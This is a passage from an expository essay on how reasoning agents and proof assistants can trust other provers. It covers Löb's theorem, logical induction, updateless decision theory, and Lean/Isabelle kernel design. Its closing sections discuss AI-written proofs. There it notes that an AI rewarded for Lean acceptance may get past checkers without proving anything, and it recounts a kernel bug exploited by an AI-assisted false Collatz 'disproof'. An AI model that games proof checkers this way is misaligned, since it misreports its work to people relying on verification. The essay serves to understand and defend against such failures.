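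The construction needs versions of Weaver's two theorems to hold for the enlarged system, which he assumes without proof. Agent 1 also has to prove that Agent 2 will do something, which is easy if Agent 2 can fall back on a slow method that is sure to work. The new licences break the box rule, which was Weaver's answer to naturalistic trust. Under them, an agent may act on ■^κ₁ G but not on the same sentence with one more box. Weaver thinks a system with infinite numbers of boxes might fix this, but he does not work it out.

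Weaver does not discuss the procrastination paradox, and his agents seem vulnerable to it. Switching on a successor counts as an action, so Agent 2 can satisfy step 1 by switching on Agent 3, which switches on Agent 4, and so on. Each has a valid licence, but none ever has to achieve the goal. Fallenstein's agent avoids this because its κ might be 0, which forces it to act at once. None of Weaver's constants can be 0, since each is one more than the next.

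## Fallible provers and trust by degrees

One reader objected to Fallenstein that real machines make mistakes and their results are less than certain. This doesn't resolve the puzzle about a flawless prover, but it suggests a different design. Instead of requiring a proof that X is safe, the designers could let the agent start the pump once it is, for example, 99.9 per cent sure that X is safe. The agent would then only have to judge how likely A is given the report, rather than derive A from it.

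### One per cent per link

Suppose the lemma reaches the agent through a line of 100 machines, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of passing on something false. The probability that none of them does so is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Yudkowsky's 63 per cent chance of disaster in a hundred rewrites is 1 minus this figure. For an endless line of thesis advisors with the same error rate, the probability is 0, so the agent seems to have a reason to reject their theorem even without a number on the display.

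All of this depends on the errors being independent. Some errors come from loose wires and flipped bits, which affect different machines at different times. But the 1 per cent might also reflect a doubt about PA, which all 100 machines use. If this shared doubt accounts for the whole 1 per cent, the lemma's probability after 100 links is 0.99, the same as after one. The endless line of advisors then does equally well, and the agent needs the number after all.

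When the machines work in parallel, multiplying can mislead in the opposite direction, by making error seem too unlikely. Suppose 100 provers each report their own proof, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all of them are wrong is 1 in 10²⁰⁰. If the whole risk comes from doubt about PA, which they all use, the chance is still 1 in 100.

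*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) has a small example of the same mistake, using a circuit with three random binary inputs. Treating every gate as independent gives a probability of 30/64 that the output is 1. The true probability is 2/8; the estimate is wrong because two of the gates share an input.

It is better to separate doubt about PA from doubt about the machines. Suppose the agent gives PA a 1 per cent chance of being unsound and each machine a 0.01 per cent chance of a fault. The probability that PA is sound and that no machine in a chain of 100 has a fault is then 0.99 × 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.98. Better hardware improves only the second factor. The first applies equally to lemmas that the agent proves itself, so doubt about PA gives it no reason to prefer its own proofs to the prover's.

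### From a report to a probability

We saw that PA proves □A → (A or PA is inconsistent). So an agent whose probabilities respect PA's theorems cannot give "□A, but not A" a higher probability than it gives to the inconsistency of PA. Suppose that before looking at the display it gave □A a probability of one half, and the inconsistency of PA one in a million. Once it learns □A, the probability that A is false is at most two in a million, so the agent starts the pump.

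The agent has used an opinion about PA's consistency that it could not have derived in PA. It does not need to prove that opinion, so Löb's theorem does not block it. But the agent and the prover are no longer equals, because the agent reasons with probabilities while the prover still works in PA. An equal prover would display something like "A, with probability 0.99". Naturalistic trust would then require the agent to assign A a probability of about 0.99 on learning that a reasoner of its own kind does so. If the prover is an exact copy of the agent, this means trusting its own kind of judgement, and self-reference could cause trouble again.

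According to Demski and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not go on to show that probabilistic agents can trust their successors. If we read the box as "I give this at least 0.99", Löb's proof breaks down at D2, which it uses twice to pass from the provability of "A implies B" and of A to the provability of B. An agent that gives 0.99 to both "A implies B" and A need only give B 0.98.

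Reading the box as "probability 1" avoids that loss, but it brings back an older problem. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) discusses this principle for a formal system S:

if S proves A, then A has probability 1.

The principle resembles the soundness schema but has a weaker conclusion, since a sentence with probability 1 need not be true. A consistent system still can't apply the principle to itself if it also has the ordinary law that a contradiction has probability 0. It could then prove that 0 = 1 has no proof, and so prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. Weaver's agent had the same trouble with the belief that 0 = 1 is not assertible. If S is a reasonable system, the principle is true of S and one can safely add it to S, but as with PA+1, the added axioms cover only proofs in S, not proofs in the new system.

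### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

The most direct attempt to give a reasoner accurate beliefs about its own probabilities came out of a MIRI workshop in November 2012. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) names Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász as the authors of the result and describes it as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that no formula of arithmetic can define arithmetical truth. They let the language contain a symbol P for the reasoner's own probabilities, and they require, for every sentence A and all rational numbers a and b:

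if a < P(A) < b, then the reasoner gives probability 1 to the sentence "a < P(A) < b".

So the reasoner knows each of its probabilities to any finite precision, but it may never know one exactly. The inequalities have to be strict. A comment under *Walkthrough of Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* quotes the premise as a ≤ P(A) ≤ b, which cannot be right. If A is a tautology, then P(A) = 1, and setting a = b = 1 would make the reasoner certain that 1 < P(A) < 1.

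The imprecision also resolves the liar paradox. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P(G) < 0.5". If P(G) were below 0.5, the reasoner would be certain of that and hence certain of G, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were above 0.5, the reasoner would be certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0. So P(G) must be exactly 0.5. The reasoner knows that P(G) is very close to 0.5 but not whether it is below 0.5, so no contradiction follows.

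We can use the same principle to check that Löb's theorem fails. Let H be equivalent to "P(H) > 0.5", which is a probabilistic version of Henkin's sentence. The reasoner is certain that if it gives H more than 0.5, then H is true. A probabilistic Löb's theorem would then imply that it believes H. But P(H) = 0 satisfies the principle, because the reasoner is then certain that P(H) is below 0.5 and that H is false. P(H) = 1 satisfies it too. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* (qmaurmann, 2014) began from an attempt to prove a probabilistic Löb's theorem and use it to analyse sentences of this kind, known as truth-tellers.

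Christiano and his co-authors used a fixed-point theorem to show that suitable probabilities exist. Their proof does not show how to compute them, as Yudkowsky acknowledges in his post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*.

#### Nobody presses the button

A reasoner of this kind can still put things off forever, as the logical agents in the procrastination paradox did. Suppose a series of agents all use the same probabilities P. The agent at step n presses the button only if it assigns probability less than 0.99 to the sentence Fₙ, "somebody presses the button after step n". All the agents are certain that they all follow this rule.

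1. Suppose P(Fₙ) is below 0.99 for some n.
2. A press after step n + 1 is also a press after step n, so P(Fₙ₊₁) is below 0.99 too.
3. By the reflection principle, the agents are certain that P(Fₙ₊₁) is below 0.99. They are therefore certain that the agent at step n + 1 will press the button.
4. But then P(Fₙ) is 1, which contradicts step 1.

So P(Fₙ) is at least 0.99 for every n, and nobody ever presses the button. These agents are at least 99 per cent confident in a false belief about one another, whereas the agents in Herreshoff's sequence held a false belief about ψ.

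If P(Fₙ) is always above 0.99, the agents are also certain, for each step, that nobody presses the button at that step. But they think it almost certain that somebody presses it at some step. Gaifman's condition would forbid this combination, because it requires the probability that some number has a property to be the limit of the probabilities that one of the first n numbers has it.

However, no program can produce probabilities that meet the condition for all of arithmetic. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) derives a more general result from Tarski's theorem. Sentences that a calculation can settle get probability 1 if true and 0 if false. Gaifman's condition then extends this to sentences with one quantifier, then two, and so on. Every true sentence of arithmetic would have probability 1 and every false one 0, so a formula that defined these probabilities would also define truth.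 Any reasoner we can build must therefore break the condition somewhere. Such a reasoner can be sure of every instance of a general statement but unsure of the statement itself, which is the problem of quantified belief again.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, gives an algorithm for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences. A *logical inductor* revises these probabilities every day, while a separate process feeds it theorems of a system such as PA. The probabilities work like market prices. A share in a sentence A pays one dollar if A is true, and an inductor that gives A a probability of 0.7 will buy or sell such shares at 70 cents. By definition, no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount.

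An inductor over PA learns to trust PA in a limited way. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability that the inductor assigns on day n to "PA has no contradiction with a proof of at most f(n) symbols" approaches 1 as n increases. By Pudlák's theorem, proofs of these statements get longer as the bound rises, so an agent that needs proofs has to do more work. The inductor becomes confident in the statements without proving them. It also comes to trust stronger systems such as set theory in the same way, if they are consistent, and learns to distrust inconsistent ones even when the shortest proof of a contradiction is very long.

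An inductor's probability that PA has no contradiction of any length settles strictly between 0 and 1, and nothing guarantees that it is high. The pump's calculation made A nearly certain given □A by starting from a one-in-a-million chance that PA is inconsistent, but an inductor may put that chance much higher. The inductor can be more confident in A when the inputs are bounded. If A failed for an input of moderate size, PA would have a contradiction of a length we can estimate, and in the long run the inductor gives that almost no probability.

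#### The self-trust theorem

The inductor also estimates its own future probabilities, and on average it expects no change. If it expected to raise its probability for A from 0.6 to 0.8 by next month, it would already have done so.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) points out that expecting no change in one's probabilities on average is weaker than trust. A reasoner might give A probability one half and think it equally likely to end up sure of A or sure of its negation, but also think it will be wrong in either case. Its expected future probability for A is one half, the same as its current probability, but it doesn't trust its future self at all.

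The self-trust theorem in *Logical Induction* rules this out. Roughly, it states that

P_now(A | P_later(A) > p) is at least about p.

If the inductor learned that it would later be more than 95 per cent sure of the lemma, it would immediately assign the lemma a probability of at least about 95 per cent, even if it had thought the lemma unlikely.

The exact theorem concerns an endless list of sentences A₁, A₂ and so on, which a program can write out efficiently. "Now" is day n, "later" is some day f(n) after it, and the inequality holds up to an error that shrinks to zero as n grows. The theorem guarantees nothing about a particular lemma on a particular day, so an engineer who switches on a logical inductor cannot tell from it when the inductor's trust in itself becomes reliable.

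The condition "P_later(A) > p" is also blurred, so a case in which the later probability is only just above p counts in part. Sentences like the liar make this necessary. Let A be the sentence "on day f(n), the inductor gives this sentence less than 0.5". If the later probability is 0.5 or more, A is false, and the inductor knows it. The inductor therefore should not give A one half if it learns that the later probability will be exactly 0.5. If it learns only that the later probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it gives A about one half. It can trust its future self in general and still expect to do better than its future self on a paradox it can foresee.

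#### Another reasoner's reports

The theorem is stated only for the inductor's own later beliefs. Those beliefs are the output of a program on a given day, and the mathematics does not depend on which machine runs the program. Suppose the prover is an exact copy of the agent that started from the same data and has run for longer. Then the sentence "the prover gives A more than 0.95 on day f(n)" is about the agent's own later probabilities, and the theorem applies to it. The paper does not draw this conclusion. If it is right, a logical inductor has naturalistic trust in exact copies that have run for longer, at least in the limit. Whether the display shows the copy's output is still an empirical question.

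A prover that runs a different program or has received different information is not covered, but the inductor can still learn from its record if that record is good. If a program can efficiently generate the prover's reports, and every report is a theorem, the inductor comes to believe each one about as fast as it appears, often long before it could find the proof. The display in the pump room may not meet the first condition, because it shows whatever the prover has proved, and producing that list may take all the work the agent hoped to avoid.

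### Arguments that fall short of proof

The agent might also accept reasons weaker than proofs. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* describes a *heuristic estimator*, a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. The program treats events as independent unless it is given an argument that they aren't. Mathematicians reason like this when they estimate how many pairs of primes differ by two, although nobody has proved that there are infinitely many such pairs.

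An appendix to the paper discusses what it would mean for an estimator to trust itself. Suppose the estimator receives an argument that there is a good argument for some quantity being large. If it trusted itself, it would raise its estimate before seeing the second argument. Löb's theorem does not seem to prevent this, because the estimator treats the argument's existence only as a reason to believe the conclusion, and later arguments may outweigh that reason. It does not have to give a high probability to the implication "if a good argument exists, then the conclusion is true".

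With such a rule, an estimator that accepted set theory might conclude that set theory is almost certainly consistent. For each finite list of the theory's axioms, set theory proves that the list is consistent, and it also proves that such a proof always exists. The estimator would count each proof as a reason to believe that its list is consistent. There are only countably many lists, so it could be almost sure of all of them together. An agent that relies only on proofs cannot take this last step from every instance to the general statement.

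The appendix presents this as speculation and advises most readers to skip it. Nobody has built an estimator that meets the paper's requirements. Another difficulty is that good heuristic arguments can exist both for and against a claim, whereas a sound system never proves both a claim and its negation. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, with no reason to expect either. The best estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 raises the estimate to 1, but B and C may both be −1, in which case the sum is −1 and a valid argument has made the estimate worse. The paper grants that somebody who looks for misleading arguments will usually find them. An agent would therefore learn much less from a display announcing only that a good argument for the lemma exists than from the prover's display, unless the agent knew how the machine had chosen what to announce.

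### When to defer to an expert

Philosophers have asked the same question about people. When should one adopt somebody else's probabilities as one's own? The simplest condition, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984 for a person's own future opinions, is exact agreement:

given that the expert's probability for A is t, yours is t.

This works for an expert who is certain what its own probabilities are, but fails for a *modest* expert, who is not. Suppose you learn a modest expert's complete list of probabilities. You are now certain that this is the expert's list, but the expert is not, so you must disagree with it on at least one sentence.

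In 2013 Adam Elga proposed a repair, which is to adopt the probabilities that the expert would have after learning its own list. Kevin Dorst, Benjamin Levinstein and colleagues argued in *Deference Done Better* (2021) that this asks too little, because one can meet the condition while regarding the expert as a guide to what is false. They proposed a condition called *total trust*. For every quantity V and every number t,

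given that the expert's estimate of V is at least t, your estimate of V is at least t.

Applied to a single sentence, this has almost the same form as the self-trust theorem for logical inductors, except that it has no blurring or limit. Both use "at least" instead of exact agreement, which allows the expert to be unsure of itself.

Totally trusting an expert is equivalent to being at least as happy, for every decision, to choose by the expert's probabilities as by your own. An agent that totally trusted the prover would let it decide about the pump. But few agents could trust a prover on everything. If the agent has noticed a crack in the casing and the prover has not, the agent should defer to the prover about routine R but make its own decision about the pump.

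These conditions describe trust but do not show how an agent could come to trust an expert. An agent that meets the condition for total trust already believes that the expert's estimates are good.

### Trust as leaving the other alone

Demski and colleagues also define trust through decisions. One agent trusts another, with respect to a particular range of possible modifications, if it does not prefer to make any of them when given the chance. This definition suits the successor case, where the agent has to decide whether to leave the pump to a machine whose choices it cannot foresee. It suits the display less well, since an agent may not want to rewire a prover and still not know whether to believe it.

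Their agents follow *updateless decision theory*, or UDT, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. Such an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it saw its present situation. The first theorem is about a version that chooses a complete policy, with an action for every possible observation, in one calculation. It assumes only that an agent's reward depends on what it does and not on how it is built. Any policy in which the agent rewires itself then has an equivalent that produces the same behavior without the rewiring, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewire itself. The paper calls this unsatisfying because the agent makes every decision at the start and so has no later decision to trust.

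An older version, UDT 1.0, chooses one action at a time, so it can fail when its choices have to fit together. Suppose somebody asks the agent twice to press a red or a green button, telling it which round it is in but erasing its memory between rounds. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If the agent believes that it will probably press red in the other round, it presses red in this one. An agent stuck in this way would have a good reason to rewire itself, so any theorem about UDT 1.0 has to assume that such cases don't arise. The second theorem assumes that whatever belongs to a better overall policy also looks at least as good one action at a time, which the paper calls a "bold and unjustifiable assumption".

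#### The main theorem and its assumptions

In the third theorem, the agent reasons about its later decision. Suppose the agent could solder the pump's controller now so that it takes a particular action tomorrow. The agent and tomorrow's controller use the same rule, utilities and original probabilities.

1. Soldering in the action is worth exactly as much as pretending to solder when the controller would take that action anyway. This assumes that the world does not punish or reward the soldering itself, and that each modification fixes only one later action.
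2. That value is no higher than the value of the best possible pair, consisting of something the agent does now without soldering and something the controller does tomorrow.
3. The agent expects to do at least this well if it knows only that the controller will take the action from the best pair, without knowing which action that is. The paper calls this assumption "Faith in Joint Argmax".
4. The controller's own rule, applied tomorrow to tomorrow's choice alone, picks that same action. This assumption excludes traps like the one with the buttons.
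5. The agent already knows that the controller follows the rule, so being told so does not change its estimates.

Some action without soldering is therefore at least as good as soldering. The fourth theorem, proved in an appendix, is a variant that uses slightly different versions of the assumptions in steps 3 and 4.

The agent never has to predict what the controller will do or prove that the controller's actions are safe, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle. But the argument depends heavily on step 3. Demski and colleagues compare this step to knowing how good your next move in chess will be before you know what the move is. They concede that this comes close to assuming that the agent can foresee the decision. The argument also involves expectations about expectations, so a rigorous version would need a framework such as the one by Christiano and his co-authors, which is uncomputable.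 The paper describes its results as sketches.

The theorem does not show that the controller is any good, because an agent with mistaken probabilities would leave alone a controller that shares its mistakes. The theorem also does not apply to a machine whose probabilities or goals differ from the agent's, because the proof uses a single set of each throughout.

Logical induction is hard to combine with UDT, although it looks like the natural way to make the theorem realistic. An updateless agent relies on its earliest probabilities, and a logical inductor's earliest probabilities can be almost anything because it has done so little computation. To weigh its possible future states of belief, the agent also needs probabilities for sentences that describe those states in full. On any given day, such sentences are far longer than the ones to which an inductor has assigned a probability. Sam Eisenstat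 has proposed extra rules for these long sentences, and Demski and his co-authors conjecture that further rules of this sort would be enough for a better theorem.

#### Replacing faith with experience

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned draft about the third theorem, tries to weaken step 3. It shows that if the agent's expectation in that step falls short of the best pair's value by at most ε, the shortfall does not grow in the rest of the argument, so the agent prefers soldering by at most ε. It then considers an agent that faces the same pair of decisions repeatedly and tracks how each pair of actions turns out. Under conditions on how well the agent learns, the average shortfall across rounds tends to zero. The draft treats steps 4 and 5 similarly.

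The main version needs two requirements to replace the assumption that the agent knows everything. The agent's action in one situation must carry no information about its action in the other, and one action now must be the best whatever the controller does tomorrow. The draft discusses possible ways to drop the first requirement, such as settling for a weaker standard than the best overall result, or requiring the agent to explore by trying actions whose value it does not yet know.

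Exploration is hard to reconcile with a rule that the agent may start the pump only when doing so is safe. The average is also a weak guarantee, because it can tend to zero while large errors continue, as long as they become rare enough. And as Demski and colleagues note, an agent cannot learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea, because it never reaches a time when all the consequences are known.

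## How working proof systems accept outside results

Proof assistants often use results from outside programs, which may be faster than the assistant but less reliable. When such a program returns a theorem, the assistant's designers can have it rebuild the proof, check a certificate supplied with the theorem, or accept the theorem and record an extra assumption. In each case, a small part of the assistant, the *kernel*, determines what counts as a theorem.

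### The kernel

The design goes back to Edinburgh LCF, which Robin Milner and his assistants built in the 1970s. LCF keeps its theorems in a special data type, and the programming language lets only the kernel create values of that type. Each kernel function carries out one primitive rule of inference. HOL, a later proof assistant with the same design, has eight such rules, according to Harrison's *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving* (1995).

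Users can write search programs of any complexity, but these programs can produce a theorem only by calling the kernel. An error in one may make it fail or run forever, but it won't yield a false theorem.

LCF does not store proofs. *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle (25 Years Later)* (Paulson, 2012) quotes a 1979 preface that counts this as a practical gain, because large proofs tended to clog up the computer's working space. When LCF uses an old theorem, it therefore relies on the theorem's history without having a record of it. The file of theorems in the notebook discussion was also safe because of its history, since every entry followed from PA's axioms and earlier entries. In LCF, the programming language blocks any theorem that was not derived from the axioms and earlier theorems.

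Newer proof assistants such as Lean and Coq (now called Rocq) store proofs, so other programs can check them. But they don't recheck every proof themselves. A Lean user who imports a library usually loads compiled files, often produced by another copy of Lean on another computer. Lean accepts the theorems in these files without running their proofs through its kernel again.

This is close to naturalistic trust. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent it, because Lean's designers had it load A, so it never has to derive A from □A. Anyone who doubts a library can replay the stored proofs with a separate tool, lean4checker.

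### Rebuilding the proof

Isabelle is a proof assistant with a kernel like LCF's. Its tool Sledgehammer sends the user's current goal to outside provers such as Vampire, E and SPASS. Paulson (2022) recalls in *Sledgehammer* that by 2005 the tool's designers wanted it to require little effort from the user and deliver proofs as source text. They also decided not to trust the outside provers.

Suppose an engineer has described the pump in Isabelle and wants to prove the lemma A.

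1. Sledgehammer picks several hundred earlier theorems that look relevant to A.
2. It translates A and these theorems into a language that the outside provers can read.
3. If a prover succeeds, Sledgehammer notes which theorems the proof used, perhaps five of the several hundred.
4. It gives those five to metis, a prover inside Isabelle whose steps all go through the kernel.
5. If metis finds a proof, Sledgehammer offers the engineer a line of text that calls metis with the five theorems.

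Sledgehammer usually discards everything in the outside proof except the list of axioms used. We saw that such a list would let the agent infer A without a proof, but Isabelle uses it only to shorten its own search. The outside prover may even be wrong, because some of the translations in step 2 are unsound and can make a false statement provable. Paulson explains in *Three Years of Experience with Sledgehammer* that nobody needs to trust the output, since Isabelle proves the goal again.

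Step 4 can fail. The 2019 Isabelle manual says that the text Sledgehammer produces "usually (but not always)" reconstructs the proof, and the FAQ in *Hammering Away* (Blanchette, 2025) still includes a question about why metis fails. The engineer then has some reason to think that a proof exists but has no theorem, much like the agent in front of the display.

Isabelle can also replay an outside proof step by step. Lachnitt, Fleury and colleagues (2025) extended the solver cvc5 to write out its proofs in Alethe, a format that Isabelle can replay. Until then, Isabelle could replay Alethe proofs only from the solver veriT.

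### Checking a certificate

A *SAT solver* takes a list of conditions on true-or-false variables and looks for values that satisfy them all. If it finds some, anyone can check them. If no values work, the solver can supply a certificate, which is a list of steps leading to a contradiction. Take these conditions on p and q:

- p or q
- p or not q
- not p or q
- not p or not q

A certificate needs two lines here. The first line is "p". To check it, the checker assumes p is false. Then "p or q" makes q true, and "p or not q" makes q false, so p must be true. The second line is a contradiction. It follows because, with p true, "not p or q" makes q true and "not p or not q" makes q false. The checker only fills in values that the conditions force, so it never has to guess.

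We can prove a checker of this kind correct once and for all:

for every list of conditions F and every certificate c, if the checker accepts c for F, then no values satisfy F.

PA can prove this sentence, even though it is a general guarantee covering certificates nobody has seen. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the certificates use a propositional system much weaker than PA. The agent reasoning in set theory could believe a prover working in PA for the same reason.

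Certificates can be enormous. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used SAT solvers on a problem about Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 with a² + b² = c². They wanted to know whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple has a single colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. The solvers took about two days on 800 processor cores and produced a certificate of almost 200 terabytes. Other people can rebuild it from a compressed version of 68 gigabytes, and Nature reported that rebuilding and checking it would take about 30,000 hours of processor time. That is nearly as much processor time as the original search took, so the certificate removes the need to trust the solvers but saves little computation.

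Luís Cruz-Filipe, João Marques-Silva and Peter Schneider-Kamp later verified the whole proof with a checker they extracted from a correctness proof in Coq. They also proved that the conditions given to the solvers correctly express the colouring problem, which cannot be established from the certificate alone.

### Recording an assumption

An *oracle* in Isabelle is a program whose results Isabelle accepts without proof. Isabelle checks that the statement is well formed and marks the resulting theorem, along with everything derived from it, as dependent on the oracle. Users can print the list of oracles behind any theorem. Isabelle's own proof method eval uses an oracle. It compiles a statement into a program, runs the program and accepts the answer.

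Lean has a similar feature, which its users call native evaluation. If a goal comes down to whether a calculation returns "true", the kernel can do the calculation by applying definitions one at a time, but compiled code is much faster. Lean's documentation describes a function that compiles and runs the calculation, confirms that it returns "true", and adds that fact as an axiom.

Until early 2026, one general axiom, in effect a soundness schema for the compiler, covered all these calculations. Lean listed it as "trustCompiler" for every theorem that used it. In *ofReduceBool and all that*, Carneiro (2025) objected that users were trusting far more than the compiler. Library authors can tell Lean to run different code in place of a function's definition, with no limit on the number of replacements.

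In *Heads up*, Breitner (2026) announced a change that gives each calculation its own axiom. Users can now see which calculations a theorem depends on and jump to the step that added each axiom. This is like giving the agent one sentence for each report instead of the whole soundness schema. But a single false axiom still makes everything provable.

Compiled code does sometimes return false answers. In October 2025 Irving (2025) posted a short example in which the kernel calculated that a 64-bit number was 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 and the compiled code returned 1. Both results counted as theorems, so together they proved a contradiction. Another user had fixed the compiler by the next morning.

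Lean's tool bv_decide proves statements about strings of bits by sending the problem to an outside SAT solver, which returns a certificate. Lean then compiles its own checker, runs it on the certificate, and records the checker's answer as an axiom. Users have to trust the compiled checker, but not the solver.

### Harrison's doubts about reflection rules

Harrison's survey examines another way to use fast programs without adding a new assumption for each result. Users first prove inside the assistant that a new procedure accepts only statements that have ordinary proofs. When the procedure accepts A, the assistant has □A. A *reflection rule*, which is a practical application of Parikh's rule, then lets it write A without constructing the ordinary proof.

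The □ in the rule must refer to the assistant as it was before anyone added the rule. Suppose that □ also covers proofs that use the rule. Then for any sentence A:

1. Given a proof of □A, one more use of the rule gives a proof of A. The assistant can prove this fact about itself, which is □□A → □A.
2. Line 1 is the soundness axiom for the sentence □A, so by Löb's theorem the assistant proves □A.
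3. By the rule, it proves A.

A proof assistant with this rule would therefore prove everything. Nuprl's developers, who were building an assistant for constructive mathematics, considered two ways to avoid this. They could build a sequence of logics, each of which adds the rule for the one below. Or they could keep one logic, number every use of the rule, and require any use inside the proof that it refers to to have a lower number. Because the numbers decrease at every step, a chain of uses must end, as Fallenstein wanted for chains of reliance.

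Harrison concluded that proof assistants had no clear need for reflection rules. Supporters of these rules claimed that expanding every proof into primitive steps was hopelessly slow, but he found no evidence for this. Most of the work in automatic proof is search, which a program can do by any method before passing a short proof to the kernel. He tested the claim on binary decision diagrams, a technique for large logical formulas that he chose because it looked hard to expand. His version was about 40 times slower than direct code, which is a nuisance but seldom makes a problem impossible. HOL users also spent most of their time thinking rather than waiting for the computer.

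Some provable sentences, such as G(10), have proofs too long to write down. But Harrison asked whether anyone would encounter one in mathematics or engineering, and as of 1995 nobody had given an example.

His other reasons concern programming. A reflection rule saves time only if the assistant runs the new procedure as compiled code. Users would then have to prove something about that code, which is hard because most programming languages are so complicated. In existing systems, people instead proved a mathematical description of the procedure correct and assumed that the code matched it. The mismatch in Irving's example shows how that assumption can fail. Only one major assistant, NQTHM by Robert Boyer and J Moore, had used reflection in practice, and its users rarely used it.

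Coq users have since come to use verified procedures routinely, without a reflection rule. Coq's kernel can run programs written in its logic, so a proof that a procedure is correct, together with a run of that procedure, makes an ordinary Coq proof. Georges Gonthier's 2005 proof of the four-colour theorem relies heavily on this. Harrison had himself argued that one can often use verified procedures inside a rich enough logic.

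### Proofs written by AI

AI systems now write many of the proofs that proof assistants check. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which its developers described in Nature in November 2025, wrote Lean proofs for three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the solutions. Harmonic's Aristotle produced Lean proofs for five of the six problems in 2025. According to slides from Lean (2026), a general-purpose AI has translated zlib, a widely used compression library, from C into Lean and proved a theorem about the translation.

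A checker makes such work usable even when nobody understands how the AI found it. But an AI that gets a reward whenever Lean accepts its proof may find ways to be accepted without proving anything. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones, and puts AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed in the malicious group. It describes four checks:

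- Lean's editor shows a double tick beside a theorem. This means that the kernel has accepted a proof, given whatever the imported files contain.
- A command lists the axioms behind the theorem. Three are standard, and any others show unfinished proofs, native evaluation or assumptions that somebody has added.
- The tool lean4checker replays the stored proofs through the kernel. This catches programs that have added a theorem without going through it.
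- A tool called comparator starts from a statement that the user has written separately. It builds the AI's proof in an isolated environment, exports it, replays it with one or more checkers, and confirms that it proves the user's statement.

The last check is the strictest, but it is still reliable only if Lean's logic is sound, the isolation works, the checkers don't all share a fault, and the user wrote the right statement.

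### Faults in the kernel

In July 2026 two of those checkers failed together. Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous and still-unsolved problem about a simple rule for generating numbers. He had produced it with the help of AI, according to the developers' account in Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The proof exploited a fault in how the kernel handled certain data types that contain themselves inside other types, as a tree may contain a list of smaller trees. The kernel failed to check some of the pieces, so a user could prove anything. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the fault to a short proof of a contradiction on 28 July, and the developers published a fix an hour after his report.

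The fault also affected comparator. Nanoda, a separate checker written in a different programming language, did not have this fault but had an unrelated one. The Lean Language Reference's release notes, *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), explain that Kumar's proof could exploit both at once.

Like provers that work in parallel, two checkers protect well against accidental errors if their faults are independent. They protect less well against someone searching for a proof that gets past both. An AI that keeps trying until the checkers accept its answer is doing that search, even if nobody intended it to.

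Checkers can also share a fault. Lean4Lean, another checker, derives directly from the official kernel and probably shares some of the kernel's faults, according to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*. But common ancestry doesn't reliably predict which checkers will share a fault. Notes for another release in the Lean Language Reference describe a false proof that both the official kernel and nanoda accepted, but that the developers believe Lean4Lean would have rejected.

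AI also helps to find these faults. Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a different kernel fault, which the developers fixed six days before they fixed Kumar's, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) records. It did not affect comparator. In September the security firm Trail of Bits found a fault outside the kernel, in a function that cuts up strings, while using GPT-5.6 to test a code review method. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean accepting a few lines of nonsense as a proof of the theorem.

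None of this suggests that Lean's logic is unsound. Logicians have shown that the logic is consistent if set theory with certain large cardinals is, but that result does not cover the program that implements the logic. Lean's developers extended the kernel for speed, and the additions introduced faults. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* discusses the Collatz case without claiming that other assistants are immune, since people have found soundness faults in Isabelle too. One remedy is to verify the kernel itself. Researchers have used HOL4 to verify an implementation of the kernel of HOL Light, a related assistant, though their soundness proof needs set-theoretic assumptions that go beyond HOL.

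### Whether the theorem states what its author meant

Even a perfect kernel would accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Suppose the engineer tells Lean that the pump is safe if 100 − s ≥ 0, where the pressure setting s is a natural number. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean defines 100 − 250 as 0. The condition therefore holds for every setting, and Lean will accept a proof that the pump is always safe.

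The theorem about zlib is also weaker than it may sound. It shows only that compressing data and then decompressing the result returns the original data, as long as the data fits within the size limit. A program that left the data unchanged in both directions would satisfy this too. The theorem doesn't cover whether the compressed data is smaller or whether other programs can read it. The AI's version also passed zlib's test suite, which gives some evidence about these properties.

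Mathematicians met a similar problem in November 2025, when Boris Alexeev had Aristotle work on problem 124 in an online collection of questions by Paul Erdős. Aristotle found a proof within hours, and Lean accepted it. But Terence Tao pointed out that Erdős had stated the question in three papers and left out an important condition in two of them. Without the condition, the answer follows from a known result. Aristotle had solved this easier version, and this was not caused by an error in Lean or in the translation.

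Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, notes that kernels and independent checkers both ignore the text that the user wrote. If that text is readable, a person may notice a wrong definition because the proof doesn't go as expected. In the pump example, a suspicious engineer would see that the proof of safety never mentions routine R.

### Tymoczko and Burge

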